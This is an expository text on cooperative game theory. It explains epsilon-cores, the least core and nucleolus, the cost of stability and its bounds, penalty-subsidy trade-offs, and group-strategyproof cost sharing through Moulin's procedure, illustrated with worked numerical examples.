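When the core is empty, as it is in some exchanges and for the three towns that share a water supply, under every division some group could gain by leaving. A designer can accept this if the gain is too small to justify the trouble of leaving, or someone outside the game can add enough money that no group would gain by leaving.

### Tolerating small gains

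A group that breaks away may have to draw up contracts, find premises or win over doubtful members. In 1966 Shapley and Shubik proposed two weaker versions of the core that can allow for such costs. The strong epsilon-core lets every coalition fall short by the same amount ε, whatever its size:

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N.

The weak epsilon-core has an allowance of ε per member. If |S| is the number of players in S, the condition becomes

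x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε·|S| for every coalition S other than N.

In the multiplicative epsilon-core, which Faigle and Kern defined for shared costs, the allowance is a fraction of the coalition's own value. For gains, this means

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ (1 − ε)·v(S) for every coalition S other than N.

The right version of the relaxed core depends on what makes leaving costly. A legal fee for setting up a new partnership is a fixed amount per coalition, while each member who moves house pays separately. In *Computing Stable Coalitions*, Anshelevich and Sekar (2015) interpret the multiplicative version as a switching cost, where employees stay with a firm unless they could earn some multiple of their current pay elsewhere.

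All three sets are non-empty once ε is large enough. The least core is the strong epsilon-core for the smallest ε that makes it non-empty. Some authors allow negative ε when the core is non-empty, but payment rules built on the least core do not.

In the 90/120 game, where any pair can earn 90 and all three players 120, the strong version requires each pair to receive at least 90 − ε. Adding the three requirements gives 2 × 120 ≥ 270 − 3ε, so ε must be at least 10. At ε = 10, every pair receives exactly 80, and the only possible division is (40, 40, 40). The weak version allows a pair to receive up to 2ε less than 90, so an ε of 5 is enough. The multiplicative version requires an ε of 1/9, because 80 is one ninth less than 90. All three versions lead to the equal split, because only pairs have a reason to leave and all the pairs are alike.

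The least core can still contain many divisions, since it limits only the largest shortfall. Suppose players 4 and 5 join the 90/120 game with a separate project that earns 20 if they both take part and nothing otherwise, which raises the total to 140. The smallest ε is still 10 and the first three players still receive 40 each, but players 4 and 5 can split their 20 in any way, even 20 and 0. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is always a single division. It makes the largest shortfall v(S) − x(S) as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. Here, once the largest shortfalls are 10, the next to consider are those of coalitions such as players 1, 2 and 4, who could earn 90 and receive 80 + x₄. Their shortfall is 10 − x₄, or 10 − x₅ with player 5 in place of player 4. The larger of the two is smallest when players 4 and 5 receive 10 each, so the nucleolus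 is (40, 40, 40, 10, 10). If the core is not empty, the nucleolus is in it.

### The cost of stability

A subsidy can stabilise a game even if leaving costs nothing. Bachrach and colleagues consider an outsider who pays the players Δ on condition that they all stay together. The players can share the enlarged total v(N) + Δ however they like. The cost of stability is the smallest Δ that gives the enlarged game a core, which is the solution of a linear program:

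minimise Δ, subject to
- Δ ≥ 0,
- x(N) = v(N) + Δ,
- x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

This program finds the smallest total payout that satisfies every coalition, then subtracts v(N). By duality, when the core is empty, the cost of stability equals the best timetable's earnings minus v(N). In the 90/120 game, the timetable in which each pair works half the time earns 135, so the cost of stability is 135 − 120 = 15, and each player receives 45. For the three towns, an outsider would pay 15 of the 180 that their water supply costs. Each town would then pay 55, so any two would pay 110, the same as they would spend without the third.

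*Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018) describes three private hospitals that need an X-ray machine. A standard machine costs $5 million and can serve two hospitals, while an advanced one costs $9 million and can serve all three. However the hospitals split the $9 million, some pair will pay at least $6 million and would rather buy a standard machine. The mayor solves this by contributing $3 million and asking each hospital for $2 million, but $1.5 million would be enough. Each hospital would then pay $2.5 million, and no pair would save money by buying a standard machine.

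### Several measures of one shortfall

The weak allowance, the multiplicative allowance and the subsidy all measure the same thing on different scales. Parts of this result were folklore or scattered through the literature until Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, collected them in a theorem about shared costs. For gains, let ε_w and ε_m be the smallest weak and multiplicative allowances that give a non-empty set. If the core is empty and v(N) is positive, then

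cost of stability = n·ε_w = v(N)·ε_m / (1 − ε_m).

To prove the first equality, take a division in the weak epsilon-core and pay every player ε extra. Each coalition S receives ε·|S| more, which covers its permitted shortfall, so no coalition can gain by leaving. The extra payments total nε, and setting ε = ε_w shows that the cost of stability is at most n·ε_w. Conversely, take stable payoffs that include the smallest subsidy Δ, and deduct Δ/n from every player. The payoffs now total v(N), and no coalition S is short by more than |S|·Δ/n. So ε_w is at most Δ/n, which together with the first bound gives Δ = n·ε_w.

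The second equality comes from scaling the payoffs instead of shifting them. If a division is in the multiplicative epsilon-core, dividing every payoff by 1 − ε gives each coalition at least v(S) and raises the total to v(N)/(1 − ε). Multiplying stable payoffs by 1 − ε reverses this. The smallest stable total is therefore v(N)/(1 − ε_m), and subtracting v(N) gives the formula. In the 90/120 game, both expressions equal 15, since 3 × 5 = 15 and 120 × (1/9)/(8/9) = 15.

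*Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (2015) calls the ratio of the smallest stable total to v(N) the relative cost of stability. Here it is 135/120, or 9/8. The paper links this ratio to optimisation by equating it with the integrality gap, which is the value of the best timetable divided by the value of the best division of the players into full-time teams.

Although the measures are equivalent, they can lead to different divisions. Suppose control of a company is worth 120. One large shareholder has a majority with any one of three small shareholders, and the three small shareholders also have a majority together. Nobody has a veto, so the core is empty. The best timetable gives each of the three mixed pairs a third of the time and the group of three small shareholders two thirds, and earns 200. The cost of stability is therefore 80, and the only stable payoffs with that subsidy are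 80 for the large shareholder and 40 for each small one. Deducting 20 from each payoff gives the weak solution, in which the large shareholder gets 60 and each small one gets 20. Multiplying each payoff by 0.6 gives the multiplicative solution, in which they get 48 and 24.

| | 90/120 game | Shareholder game |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stability | 15 | 80 |
| Payoffs with the subsidy | (45, 45, 45) | (80, 40, 40, 40) |
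| Weak epsilon | 5 | 20 |
| Division at that epsilon | (40, 40, 40) | (60, 20, 20, 20) |
| Multiplicative epsilon | 1/9 | 2/5 |
| Division at that epsilon | (40, 40, 40) | (48, 24, 24, 24) |
| Strong epsilon | 10 | 48 |
| Division at that epsilon | (40, 40, 40) | (48, 24, 24, 24) |

The weak version treats the large shareholder better because it lets the three small shareholders fall short by a total of 60, but lets a pair of the large shareholder and one small shareholder fall short by only 40. A designer must therefore decide which kind of allowance is reasonable, even though the theorem makes the sizes interchangeable.

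The theorem also covers the extended core, which Bejan and Gómez introduced in 2009. It contains every division of v(N) that becomes stable when the smallest possible subsidy goes to the right players. In the 90/120 game, this includes all divisions that give nobody more than 45. For example, (45, 45, 30) is in the extended core because paying all 15 to player 3 makes it stable.

Two details matter when applying these formulas. The first concerns shared costs, for which Zou and colleagues require each coalition to pay at most (1 + ε)·c(S) and obtain

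cost of stability = c(N)·ε_m / (1 + ε_m).

For the three towns, ε_m is 1/11, because a pair pays 120 instead of 110, and the formula gives a subsidy of 180 × (1/11)/(12/11) = 15. The multiplicative epsilon is therefore 1/9 when the situation is described in savings and 1/11 when it is described in costs. The strong and weak allowances and the subsidy are the same in both descriptions.

The weak epsilon-core also allows negative payoffs. Suppose there are ten players, two of whom could each earn 1 alone, while the other eight contribute nothing and all ten together earn only 1. The cost of stability is 1, so the theorem gives a weak epsilon of 0.1. This requires the eight to pay 0.1 each so that the other two can receive 0.9 each. If nobody can be made to pay, one of the two receives at most 0.5, so the allowance has to be 0.5. Bachrach and colleagues show that in games where adding players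 never lowers a coalition's worth, the allowance without negative payoffs is between 1/n and 1/2 of the cost of stability.

### Why the strong epsilon-core is different

The strong version allows a coalition of two the same shortfall as a coalition of fifty. No single conversion factor therefore turns its epsilon into a subsidy. Write ε_s for the smallest strong allowance. For any game without a core,

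(n / (n − 1))·ε_s ≤ cost of stability ≤ n·ε_s,

and if the game is superadditive, meaning that separate groups never lose by merging, √n can replace n on the right.

The lower bound follows from the argument above. If we deduct Δ/n from each player's stable payoff, a coalition with n − 1 members is short by at most Δ(n − 1)/n, and the bound is smaller for smaller coalitions. So ε_s is at most Δ(n − 1)/n.

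For the upper bound, take a division in the least core and the weights λ(S) of the best timetable. Each coalition's value is at most x(S) + ε_s. Multiplying by the weights and adding up shows that the timetable earns at most v(N) + ε_s × (the sum of the weights), so

cost of stability ≤ ε_s × (the sum of the weights).

The weights add up to 3/2 in the 90/120 game and 5/3 in the shareholder game. The limits, 10 × 3/2 = 15 and 48 × 5/3 = 80, are both exact.

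In a superadditive game with 100 players, the subsidy can be anywhere from about 1.01 to 10 times the least-core epsilon. The subsidy may have to make up epsilon for many coalitions at once, so a small epsilon is only weak evidence that a small subsidy would be enough.

### How large the subsidy can be

For superadditive games, Bachrach and colleagues prove that

cost of stability ≤ (√n − 1)·v(N).

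The proof starts from the best timetable. If two coalitions with no members in common both have time in it, they could spend some of that time working as one group without losing anything. One can therefore choose a best timetable in which every two coalitions share a member. There are then two cases:

- Some coalition T has at most √n members. Every other coalition in the timetable includes somebody from T, and each member of T has only one unit of time. So the weights add up to at most |T|, and hence to at most √n.
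- Every coalition has more than √n members. The players have n units of time in total, and a coalition uses more than √n units for each unit of its weight. So the weights again add up to less than √n.

No coalition is worth more than v(N), so the timetable earns at most √n·v(N), and the subsidy is at most that amount minus v(N).

The bound is nearly exact for games based on finite projective planes, which are arrangements of points and lines in which any two lines meet at one point. In the smallest, seven players form seven lines of three, and each player is on three lines. A coalition earns 1 if it contains a whole line and nothing otherwise. For a stable outcome, the players on each line must together receive at least 1. Summing over the seven lines counts each player's payment three times, so the total must be at least 7/3, and paying each player 1/3 achieves this. All seven players together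 earn only 1, so the subsidy is 4/3, which is more than their total earnings. In larger planes, the subsidy is roughly (√n − 2) times v(N) or higher.

Subsidies are smaller when the players are interchangeable. If a coalition's value depends only on its size, and v_k is the value of k players, the smallest stable total is n times the largest v_k/k. In the 90/120 game, a pair earns 45 per player, more than the 40 per player that all three earn, so the smallest stable total is 3 × 45 = 135. For superadditive games of this kind, the subsidy is less than v(N).

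Voting games with equal weights have a simple formula. If n voters each have weight w and a coalition needs a total weight of q to win a prize of 1, then

cost of stability = n / ⌈q/w⌉ − 1,

where ⌈q/w⌉, the ratio rounded up to a whole number, is how many voters it takes to win. Call this number k. Paying 1/k to each voter is stable, because every winning coalition has at least k members. No cheaper payment works. If the voters sit in a circle, there are n groups of k neighbours, each group must receive at least 1, and each voter belongs to k groups. The total must therefore be at least n/k.

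For three voters under majority rule, the subsidy is 3/2 − 1 = 1/2. In a committee of 100, it is about 0.96 if a win requires 51 votes, 0.49 if it requires 67, and 0 under unanimity, where every member has a veto.

For other games, one can limit the subsidy by finding a lower-cost problem whose core is not empty. *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for an association of farmers who share a vehicle to collect produce from every farm and take it to one client. The farmers must divide the cost of the shortest round trip. If distances are the same in both directions, the core is never empty for up to five farms but can be empty for six or more.

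The cheaper problem is to link the farms and the client by the shortest possible network instead of by a round trip. Removing one leg from a round trip leaves a network that links every stop, so the shortest network never costs more than the trip. Games about sharing the cost of such a network always have a nonempty core. If the farmers divide the network's cost by a core allocation, no group pays more than its own network would cost, and so no more than its own round trip would.

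The vehicle could also visit all the farms by driving along every link of the network twice, taking shortcuts past places it has already visited. The best trip therefore costs at most twice as much as the network, and the farmers' payments cover at least half of it. In 2013, Toriello and Uhan used a better approximation to show that the farmers can always cover two thirds, so a local government would never have to pay more than a third. These are worst-case limits, and an actual association might need a much smaller subsidy.

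### Combining a penalty with a subsidy

An organiser who can charge groups for leaving does not need to rely on natural switching costs. Liu, Qi and Xu (2018), in *Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation*, propose charging a penalty z to any coalition that leaves and paying a subsidy to the players if they all stay. Their function ω(z) gives the smallest subsidy that works with a penalty of z:

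ω(z) = the minimum of x(N) − v(N), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) − z for every coalition S other than N.

With no penalty, ω(0) is the cost of stability. The penalty at which the subsidy reaches zero is the least-core epsilon, so the two remedies are the ends of a single scale. In the 90/120 game, the pairs' demands require a total of at least (270 − 3z)/2, which gives

ω(z) = 15 − 1.5z for z from 0 to 10.

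With a penalty of 4, for example, the organiser pays 9 and each player receives 43.

Each extra unit of penalty reduces the subsidy by the sum of the weights in the best timetable, which is 1.5 here. The sum is always more than 1 because no coalition in the timetable contains all the players, so a penalty reduces the subsidy by more than its own size. If the penalty works, nobody pays it. But the players receive less than they would under a subsidy alone.

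The rate of exchange can vary. Qi's *Cooperative Game Models for Scheduling Problems* gives an example with four jobs that take 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours. Each hour until a job is finished costs its owner 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. If the jobs share one machine, the best order costs 115 in total. An owner who leaves can use a separate machine, and working alone would cost the four owners only 20, 18, 14 and 8, or 60 in total. Keeping them all on one machine therefore requires a subsidy of 55.

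The first 5 units of penalty reduce this subsidy by 4 each, because the binding alternative is for all four owners to leave separately and pay four penalties. After that, the binding alternative is a split into three groups, and each unit saves 3. From a penalty of 11, it is a split into two pairs, and each unit saves 2 until the subsidy reaches zero at a penalty of 19.50. Because the first units save the most, an organiser who wants to avoid a harsh penalty can still save a good deal with a mild one.

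### Computing the allowances and subsidies

All these quantities come from linear programs with a constraint for every coalition, so they are hard to compute for the same reasons as the core. Bachrach and colleagues show this for weighted voting games, in which players have different weights and a coalition earns 1 if its total weight reaches a quota. Suppose the weights are whole numbers that add to 2K and the quota is K. If the players can split into two groups of equal weight, both groups win and each must receive 1, so the subsidy is at least 1. If no such split exists, every winning coalition weighs at least K + 1. Paying each player their weight divided by K + 1 is then stable, so the subsidy is at most (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is less than 1.

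Computing the subsidy is at least as hard as deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, a standard NP-complete problem. Deciding whether a given subsidy is enough is coNP-complete for these games. The difficulty comes from large weights. If the weights are small, a method that builds coalitions one player at a time solves the problem quickly. Even with large weights, an approximation algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the true subsidy in polynomial time.

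A simpler rule pays each player their weight divided by the quota, up to a maximum of 1. These payments are always stable, and their total is at most twice the smallest stable total. But the subsidy can be much larger than necessary. If two players have a weight of 99 each and the quota is 100, both have a veto, so no subsidy is needed. The rule still pays them a total of 1.98 when the prize is 1, which requires a subsidy of 0.98.

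Besson Niebles and colleagues give a quick lower limit by considering only single players and coalitions of n − 1. For gains in a superadditive game, the subsidy must be at least

(the sum of v(N without i) over all players i) / (n − 1) − v(N).

This requires only n + 1 values, and in the 90/120 game it gives the exact subsidy, 270/2 − 120 = 15. But the limit is positive only when Matsushima's marginal core is empty, so it can fail to detect an empty core. In the earlier four-player game it is negative, although stability requires a subsidy of 5.

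Finding the smallest stable total can be hard even when finding a core division is easy. When the core is non-empty, this total determines how much an organiser could take from the players before some group left. In the example of Mary, Peter and Paul, the three earn 135 together, but a total of 102.50 is enough to satisfy every smaller group, so they would stay together even if they had to give up 32.50. Zou and colleagues study this problem for customers who share the cost of the cheapest network linking them to a source. Core shares are easy to find, but finding the largest total that the customers would pay without leaving is NP-hard. Their algorithm always finds a total at least half that large.

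### Who would pay?

A subsidy requires an outsider with money and a reason to keep the players together. In the literature, this outsider is usually a public body, such as the mayor in the hospital example or the local government that might support the farmers. Anshelevich and Sekar also mention agencies that fund research.

Whether the payer should agree depends on what would happen without the subsidy, which the cost of stability does not measure. In the 90/120 game, total earnings fall from 120 to 90 if a pair leaves, so a payer who cares about the total would spend 15 to prevent a loss of 30. If the hospitals break up, two of them share a standard machine and the other buys its own, for a total of $10 million instead of $9 million. The mayor would be paying $1.5 million to prevent $1 million of waste. Because the subsidy is a transfer, this is worthwhile if the city values the hospitals'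 money as much as its own. But even if the city could recover the whole saving, it would lose $500,000.

The subsidy is even harder to justify in the exchange where three traders hold one good each. Any two of them can already make the full gain of 90, so a subsidy of 45 produces no extra value. It can only end the bargaining, which might be worth a lot if the traders would otherwise keep abandoning one deal for another and never trade.

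Bachrach and colleagues note that Bejan and Gómez had the players fund the subsidy themselves through a tax. The tax must also fall on players who leave, because if only those who stay pay it, they get back exactly what they paid and the tax achieves nothing.

In an example from Qi, four owners each have one job, and the jobs take 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours. The cost is the sum of the jobs' finishing times plus a fee of 9.50 for each machine. Running all four jobs costs least on two machines, at 38. Any three jobs can share one machine, and the four possible groups of three would pay 25.50, 26.50, 28.50 and 31.50 on their own. These amounts add up to 112 and count each owner three times, so the owners will pay at most 112/3, or about 37.33, which is less than 38.

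Suppose the supplier of the machines now raises the fee to 10. Each group of three would pay 0.50 more, which raises the limit to 38. The four owners together owe 39, but the supplier refunds the extra 1, so they pay the original 38 and nobody gains by leaving. Only owners who stay get the refund, so the supplier has in effect imposed a penalty of 0.50 on any group that leaves, without spending its own money. *Stabilizing Grand Cooperation via Cost Adjustment* develops a general method for changing a game's existing costs in this way, without special charges for particular coalitions.

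A tax-funded subsidy therefore requires some power over those who leave. A government or the only supplier of a necessary service may have it, but a voluntary association often does not. Without that power, the money has to come from outside.

The payer may also have to support people it has no interest in. In an example from Bachrach and colleagues, any two of three voters can win 1, and an organiser wants voters 1 and 2 to stay together. If it pays only those two, each must receive 1, since voter 3 has nothing and would accept almost any offer from either of them, so the subsidy is 1. If voter 3 receives 0.50 as well, voters 1 and 2 need only 0.50 each, which their winnings cover, and the subsidy falls to the 0.50 paid to voter 3.

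All these calculations assume that the payer knows what every coalition could earn. Anshelevich and Sekar state this assumption and consider it reasonable for an authority that can predict what groups will produce. If the payer has to ask the players, they have a reason to exaggerate. In the 90/120 game, the subsidy would double to 30 if the pairs could convince the payer that each would earn 100 instead of 90.

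## Sharing costs so that no group can manipulate the result

An organiser often knows what a service costs but has to ask users what it is worth to them, as when a water company asks households what they would pay for a connection. It was already known that no truthful rule can always serve the efficient set of users and also collect exactly what the service costs. In *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, Moulin and Shenker (1996) give up efficiency and get a property stronger than truthfulness, which is that even a group of users who lie together cannot gain.

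This choice makes most sense when nobody is willing to cover a deficit. One of their examples is a neighbourhood that wants its own network of bicycle trails. If it cannot draw on the wider community's budget, the residents' payments have to cover the full cost, even if that reduces efficiency. For some services, though, preventing groups from manipulating the result also limits how much of the cost the payments can cover.

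### Shares that never rise when others join

A cost-sharing method sets a share p(i, S) for each user i when S is the set of users who receive the service. The method is cross-monotonic if nobody's share rises when others join:

p(i, S) ≤ p(i, T) whenever i belongs to T and T is part of S.

Suppose also that the shares for any set S never total more than c(S), the cost of serving it. The coalition constraints then follow in one line. For any group T within S,

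sum of p(i, S) over T ≤ sum of p(i, T) over T ≤ c(T).

The first inequality holds because each member of T would pay at least as much if T were served alone, and the second because the shares for T total at most c(T). So no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. If the shares for S also add up to exactly c(S), those shares are in the core.

A method can choose core divisions without being cross-monotonic, because the core condition applies to one set of users at a time, while cross-monotonicity links the shares across every set that might form. The nucleolus, for example, is in the core whenever the core is nonempty, but Moulin and Shenker point out that it is not cross-monotonic.

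Cross-monotonic shares can cover the full cost if costs are submodular, which means that adding a user never costs more when the group is larger. The savings then form a convex game. One suitable method charges each user the extra cost they add when users join in a fixed order. Another charges each user their Shapley value.

Now suppose each facility costs 60 and can serve at most two users. Serving one or two of three users costs 60, but serving all three takes a second facility and costs 120. These costs are not submodular, since the second user adds nothing and the third adds 60. No pair will pay more than 60, so by the same calculation as for the three towns, the three users will pay at most 90, or three quarters of the cost. They pay that much only if each pays 30. An outsider would have to cover the other 30, which is the cost of stability. Immorlica and Sabharwal (2005), in *Cost Sharing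 Schemes*, use a scaled-down version of this example to show that cross-monotonic shares cannot always recover the full cost.

A cross-monotonic method can reach the limit of 90 here by charging a user 60 if served alone and 30 if served with one or two others.

### Moulin's procedure

Hervé Moulin's procedure turns any cross-monotonic method into a rule for deciding who gets the service:

1. Each user bids the most they would pay.
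2. The organiser calculates everybody's share as if all the users were to be served.
3. Anyone whose bid is below their share drops out.
4. The organiser recalculates the shares for those who remain, and repeats step 3 until nobody drops out. The remaining users receive the service and pay their latest shares.

If users 1, 2 and 3 bid 70, 40 and 10 for the facility, their first shares are 30 each, so user 3 drops out. The shares of users 1 and 2 stay at 30, so both get the service and together cover its cost of 60.

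The procedure is group-strategyproof, meaning that if a group's joint lie makes one member better off, it makes another worse off. To prove this, let S be the set of users who get the service when everybody is truthful. Suppose a group lies, the procedure serves S′ instead, and nobody in the group is worse off.

1. Everyone in S′ values the service at no less than their share in S′. The liars among them would otherwise be losing money, which nobody does with truthful bids. The others bid truthfully and accepted their shares.
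2. Everyone in S likewise values the service at no less than their share in S. Shares are no higher in a larger set, so everyone in S or S′ would accept their share if the two sets were served together.
3. With truthful bids, the procedure therefore never drops any of these people. While they all remain, their shares are at most what they would pay in the combined set. So S already includes everyone in S′.
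4. The lie has therefore added nobody. Those in S′ pay at least as much as before, and anyone it removed now gets nothing. Nobody has gained.

The proof fails if a share can rise when someone joins. Suppose the organiser of the facility insists on recovering the full cost and charges three users 40 each, but still charges two users 30 each. If all three value the service at 35 and bid truthfully, they all drop out in the first round. If users 1 and 2 both bid 40 instead, only user 3 drops out, and users 1 and 2 each pay 30 for a service they value at 35.

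Groups can manipulate VCG even when costs are submodular. In an example from Moulin and Shenker, serving one, two or three users costs 3, 5 or 6. User 1 values the service at 4, and users 2 and 3 value it at 1.20 each. VCG serves only user 1, who pays 3. But if users 2 and 3 both bid 4, VCG serves all three users for 1 each. Users 2 and 3 gain 0.20 each, user 1 saves 2, and the organiser has to cover the remaining cost of 3. Under Moulin's procedure with equal shares, users 2 and 3 would each pay 2 after the same lie and lose 0.80.

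Users who misreport their values together under VCG need some trust in each other, because if user 2 alone bid 4, user 2 would pay 1.80 and lose 0.60. Another kind of manipulation needs no coordination. A user already served under VCG can raise their bid without changing their own payment, and this sometimes lowers a neighbour's payment at the organiser's expense.

Moulin and Shenker also state a converse for submodular costs. If a group-strategyproof rule covers the cost exactly, never pays users, never makes a truthful user worse off and guarantees the service to anyone who bids enough, then it gives the same payoffs as Moulin's procedure with some cross-monotonic method. The organiser can still choose among many such methods, for instance to favour users with an older claim. VCG offers no such choice because it fixes every payment.

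### Worthwhile service that nobody gets

Suppose the three users of the facility value it at 55, 28 and 0. The first shares are 30 each, so users 2 and 3 drop out. User 1 would then have to pay 60 and drops out too. Nobody gets the service, although serving users 1 and 2 would have created a surplus of 55 + 28 − 60 = 23.

User 2 could rescue the project by bidding 30, but would lose 2 by doing so, while user 1 would gain 25. This does not violate group-strategyproofness, because one member of the group is worse off. But if user 1 paid user 2 more than 2 but less than 25 to make this false bid, both would gain. Group-strategyproofness therefore protects only against groups whose members do not compensate each other. This limit is awkward for the theory of the core, which assumes that coalition members can transfer money freely. In this example the bribe would be beneficial, since it would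 restore the lost 23 and the two users would cover the whole cost.

Recovering only part of the cost can also lead to serving too many users. If all three users each value the facility at 35, they all accept a share of 30. Serving them costs 120 but is worth only 105 to them, a loss of 15, while serving just two of them would have produced a gain of 10.

Moulin and Shenker calculate how large the loss can be when costs are submodular and the shares cover them fully. Suppose a service costs 60 however many people use it, and the users split the cost equally. If three users value it at slightly less than 60, 30 and 20, the third refuses to pay 20, the second then refuses to pay 30, and the first refuses to pay 60. The service was worth almost 110 to them, so the loss is almost 50. With n users, the loss can approach

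60 × (Hₙ − 1), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Hₙ is the nth harmonic number. It grows without limit but slowly, from 1.83 for three users to 2.93 for ten and 5.19 for a hundred.

Equal shares are the Shapley value of this game. Moulin and Shenker prove that for any submodular cost, the Shapley value has a smaller worst-case loss of value than every other cross-monotonic method that covers the cost. VCG would lose no value, but it could run a deficit of the full 60. When each user values the service at 60, nobody pays, because the service would be worthwhile without any one of them. The worst loss of value under equal shares is 50 with three users, which is less than VCG's worst deficit, and 65 with four, which is more. The two amounts are not quite comparable, because a deficit moves money from the organiser to the users, while the value of a service that nobody provides is lost to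 everyone.

### How much of the cost such shares can recover

When a cost function is not submodular, as many are not, cross-monotonic shares may recover much less of the cost than the coalition constraints alone would allow. Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2008) developed a general technique for finding the limits on how much these shares can recover.

The edge cover problem is the simplest case. A contract costs 1 and serves either one user or two compatible users. The facility example is an edge cover problem with three users who are all compatible. Now suppose there are two groups of n users, each compatible only with users in the other group. One user from the first group and all n users from the second ask for the service. Only one of the n can share a contract with the user from the first group, so serving all n + 1 of them costs n.

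The only core division that covers the full cost has the lone user pay nothing and the others pay 1 each. But the groups could equally be reversed. Take a user v from the first group and a user w from the second. If v is the lone user, w must pay 1, so by cross-monotonicity w must also pay at least 1 when only v and w are served. If w is the lone user, v must likewise pay at least 1 when only the two are served. Together they would pay 2 for a contract that costs 1, so no cross-monotonic method can recover the full cost in both cases.

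This conflict limits how much of the cost the shares can recover. To find the limit, we pick the lone user at random from either group and average the total. Each of the n others pays at most what that user would pay if only that user and the lone user were served. In that case, the two users' shares total at most 1, so each share is at most 1/2 on average. The lone user pays at most 1. The average total is therefore at most 1 + n/2, and for some choice of the lone user the shares recover no more than that. With n = 100, they recover at most 51 of the cost of 100.

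As n grows, the limit approaches one half. *Cross-monotonic Cost-Sharing Methods for Network Design Games* gives a cross-monotonic method that always recovers half of the cost, so this is the best possible guarantee. Immorlica and Sabharwal note that shares that only have to satisfy the coalition constraints can always recover at least two thirds in edge cover problems, so requiring cross-monotonicity reduces how much of the cost can be guaranteed.

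For facility location, where cities pay to open facilities and connect to them, the limit is one third. The proof uses k groups of m cities. For every way of choosing one city from each group, there is a facility that costs 3 to open, 1 to connect to each of the chosen cities and 3 to connect to any other city. Suppose all m cities in one group want the service, along with one city from each of the other groups. A single facility can connect to all the cities from the other groups at a cost of 1 each, but to only one of the m cities at that cost, so nearly all of the m cities cost 3 each to connect.

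Yet any of the m cities could have been the close one. Serving only that city and the k − 1 cities from the other groups would cost k + 3 in total, or barely more than 1 per city. Cross-monotonicity stops the method from charging a city more than it would pay in that smaller set, where the average share is (k + 3)/k. With 100 groups of 10,000 cities each, the service costs 30,100, and for some choice of cities the shares recover at most 10,402, or about 35%. Martin Pál and Éva Tardos had already designed a method that recovers a third of the cost.

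Other limits are much lower. Könemann, Leonardi and Schäfer report two from the work of Immorlica and colleagues in *A Group-Strategyproof Mechanism for Steiner Forests*. In the set cover problem, each contract serves a fixed list of users, and the recoverable fraction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n measures the size of the problem. In the vertex cover problem, the users are links in a network that each need equipment at one of their ends, and the fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3).

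These limits apply to cross-monotonic shares, and hence to Moulin's procedure. *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing* points out that cross-monotonicity is sufficient for group-strategyproofness but not necessary when the rule need not balance the budget. A group-strategyproof rule whose shares are not cross-monotonic might therefore recover more of the cost.

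### A rule that recovers half the cost of a network

In the Steiner forest problem, each user wants to connect two points of a network, and users can share links. Könemann and colleagues designed a rule in which a region grows from each of these points, all at the same speed. Each point stays active for a time equal to half the cost of the cheapest path between its user's two points, which is how long the two regions would take to meet if there were no other users. Regions merge when they meet, and the active points in a region split the cost of its growth equally.

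These shares are cross-monotonic. If a user leaves, the regions of the others can only shrink, so each remaining point splits the cost with the same number of points or fewer. How long a point stays active does not depend on the other users.

For example, suppose A, B and C lie on a line and each of the two links costs 10. User 1 wants to connect A to B, and user 2 wants to connect A to C. Alone, user 1 would pay 10 and user 2 would pay 20. When both are served together, user 1's points A and B are active for 5 units of time, and user 2's points A and C are active for 10.

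- For the first 5 units, the two users split the growth at A and pay 2.50 each. User 1 also pays 5 for the growth at B, and user 2 pays 5 for the growth at C.
- All the regions then merge. User 2's points are the only active ones, so user 2 pays for the remaining 5 units.

User 1 pays 7.50 and user 2 pays 12.50, which covers the full cost of 20.

The rule sometimes recovers less. Suppose ten houses want to connect to a station, and a link between any two of these places costs 1. The regions around the houses and the station all meet after half a unit of time. Each house pays 0.50 for its own region and a tenth of the 0.50 for the station's, or 0.55. Together the houses pay 5.50 for a network that costs 10. In this example, charging each house 1 would cover the cost and also be cross-monotonic, so the rule can come close to its worst case even when a simpler rule would do better.

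Könemann and colleagues prove that these shares always cover at least half the cost of the network that the rule builds, and never total more than the cheapest network would cost. Their version doubles the shares, so users cover the whole cost but may pay up to twice what the cheapest network would cost. In *A group-strategyproof cost sharing mechanism for the steiner forest game* (2008), Koenemann, Leonardi and colleagues prove that no cross-monotonic method can guarantee to cover more than half the cost, even if all the users want to connect to the same point.

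The rule can also leave out users who are worth serving. Researchers often measure this loss by the social cost, which is the cost of the service plus its value to the people who do not get it. The share of the possible gain that a rule achieves is a less useful measure, since Moulin's procedure achieved none of the possible 23 in the facility example. The social cost in that example is 55 + 28 = 83 when nobody gets the service and 60 when users 1 and 2 do. Chawla, Roughgarden and Sundararajan prove in *Optimal Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Steiner Forest Problems* that with k users, the rule's social cost is at most on the order of (log k)² times the minimum. No other version of Moulin's procedure that recovers a fixed fraction of the cost has a worst case that is better by more than a constant factor.

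### Sharing a public good over time

The harmonic numbers also limit how close some rules can come to the core when there is no money to share. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies goods such as a telescope whose data several research teams can use at once. The telescope can operate on only some nights, and the organiser can deny a team access to a night's data. Each team has a fixed share of the nights. Because the teams cannot pay one another, the core is defined differently here. An outcome is in the core if no group of teams, using only its combined share of the nights, could make every member better off. It is in the γ-approximate core if no group could give every member more than 1 + γ times the benefit they get from the outcome.

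Onyeze and colleagues give each team artificial credits in proportion to its share, and treat each night as a public good that costs 1 credit. Any rule for sharing the cost of a single good (the one-shot rule) can then decide who gets the data and who pays. Because leftover credits are worthless, each team reports its true values divided by a constant, chosen so that it spends its whole budget by the end. If the one-shot rule is truthful, there is an equilibrium of this kind in which no team can gain much from any other strategy. With high probability, the outcome is in the γ-approximate core, apart from an error that vanishes over time. Here γ is the largest loss of value the one-shot rule can cause when the good costs 1. For Moulin's procedure with equal shares, γ is Hₙ − 1.

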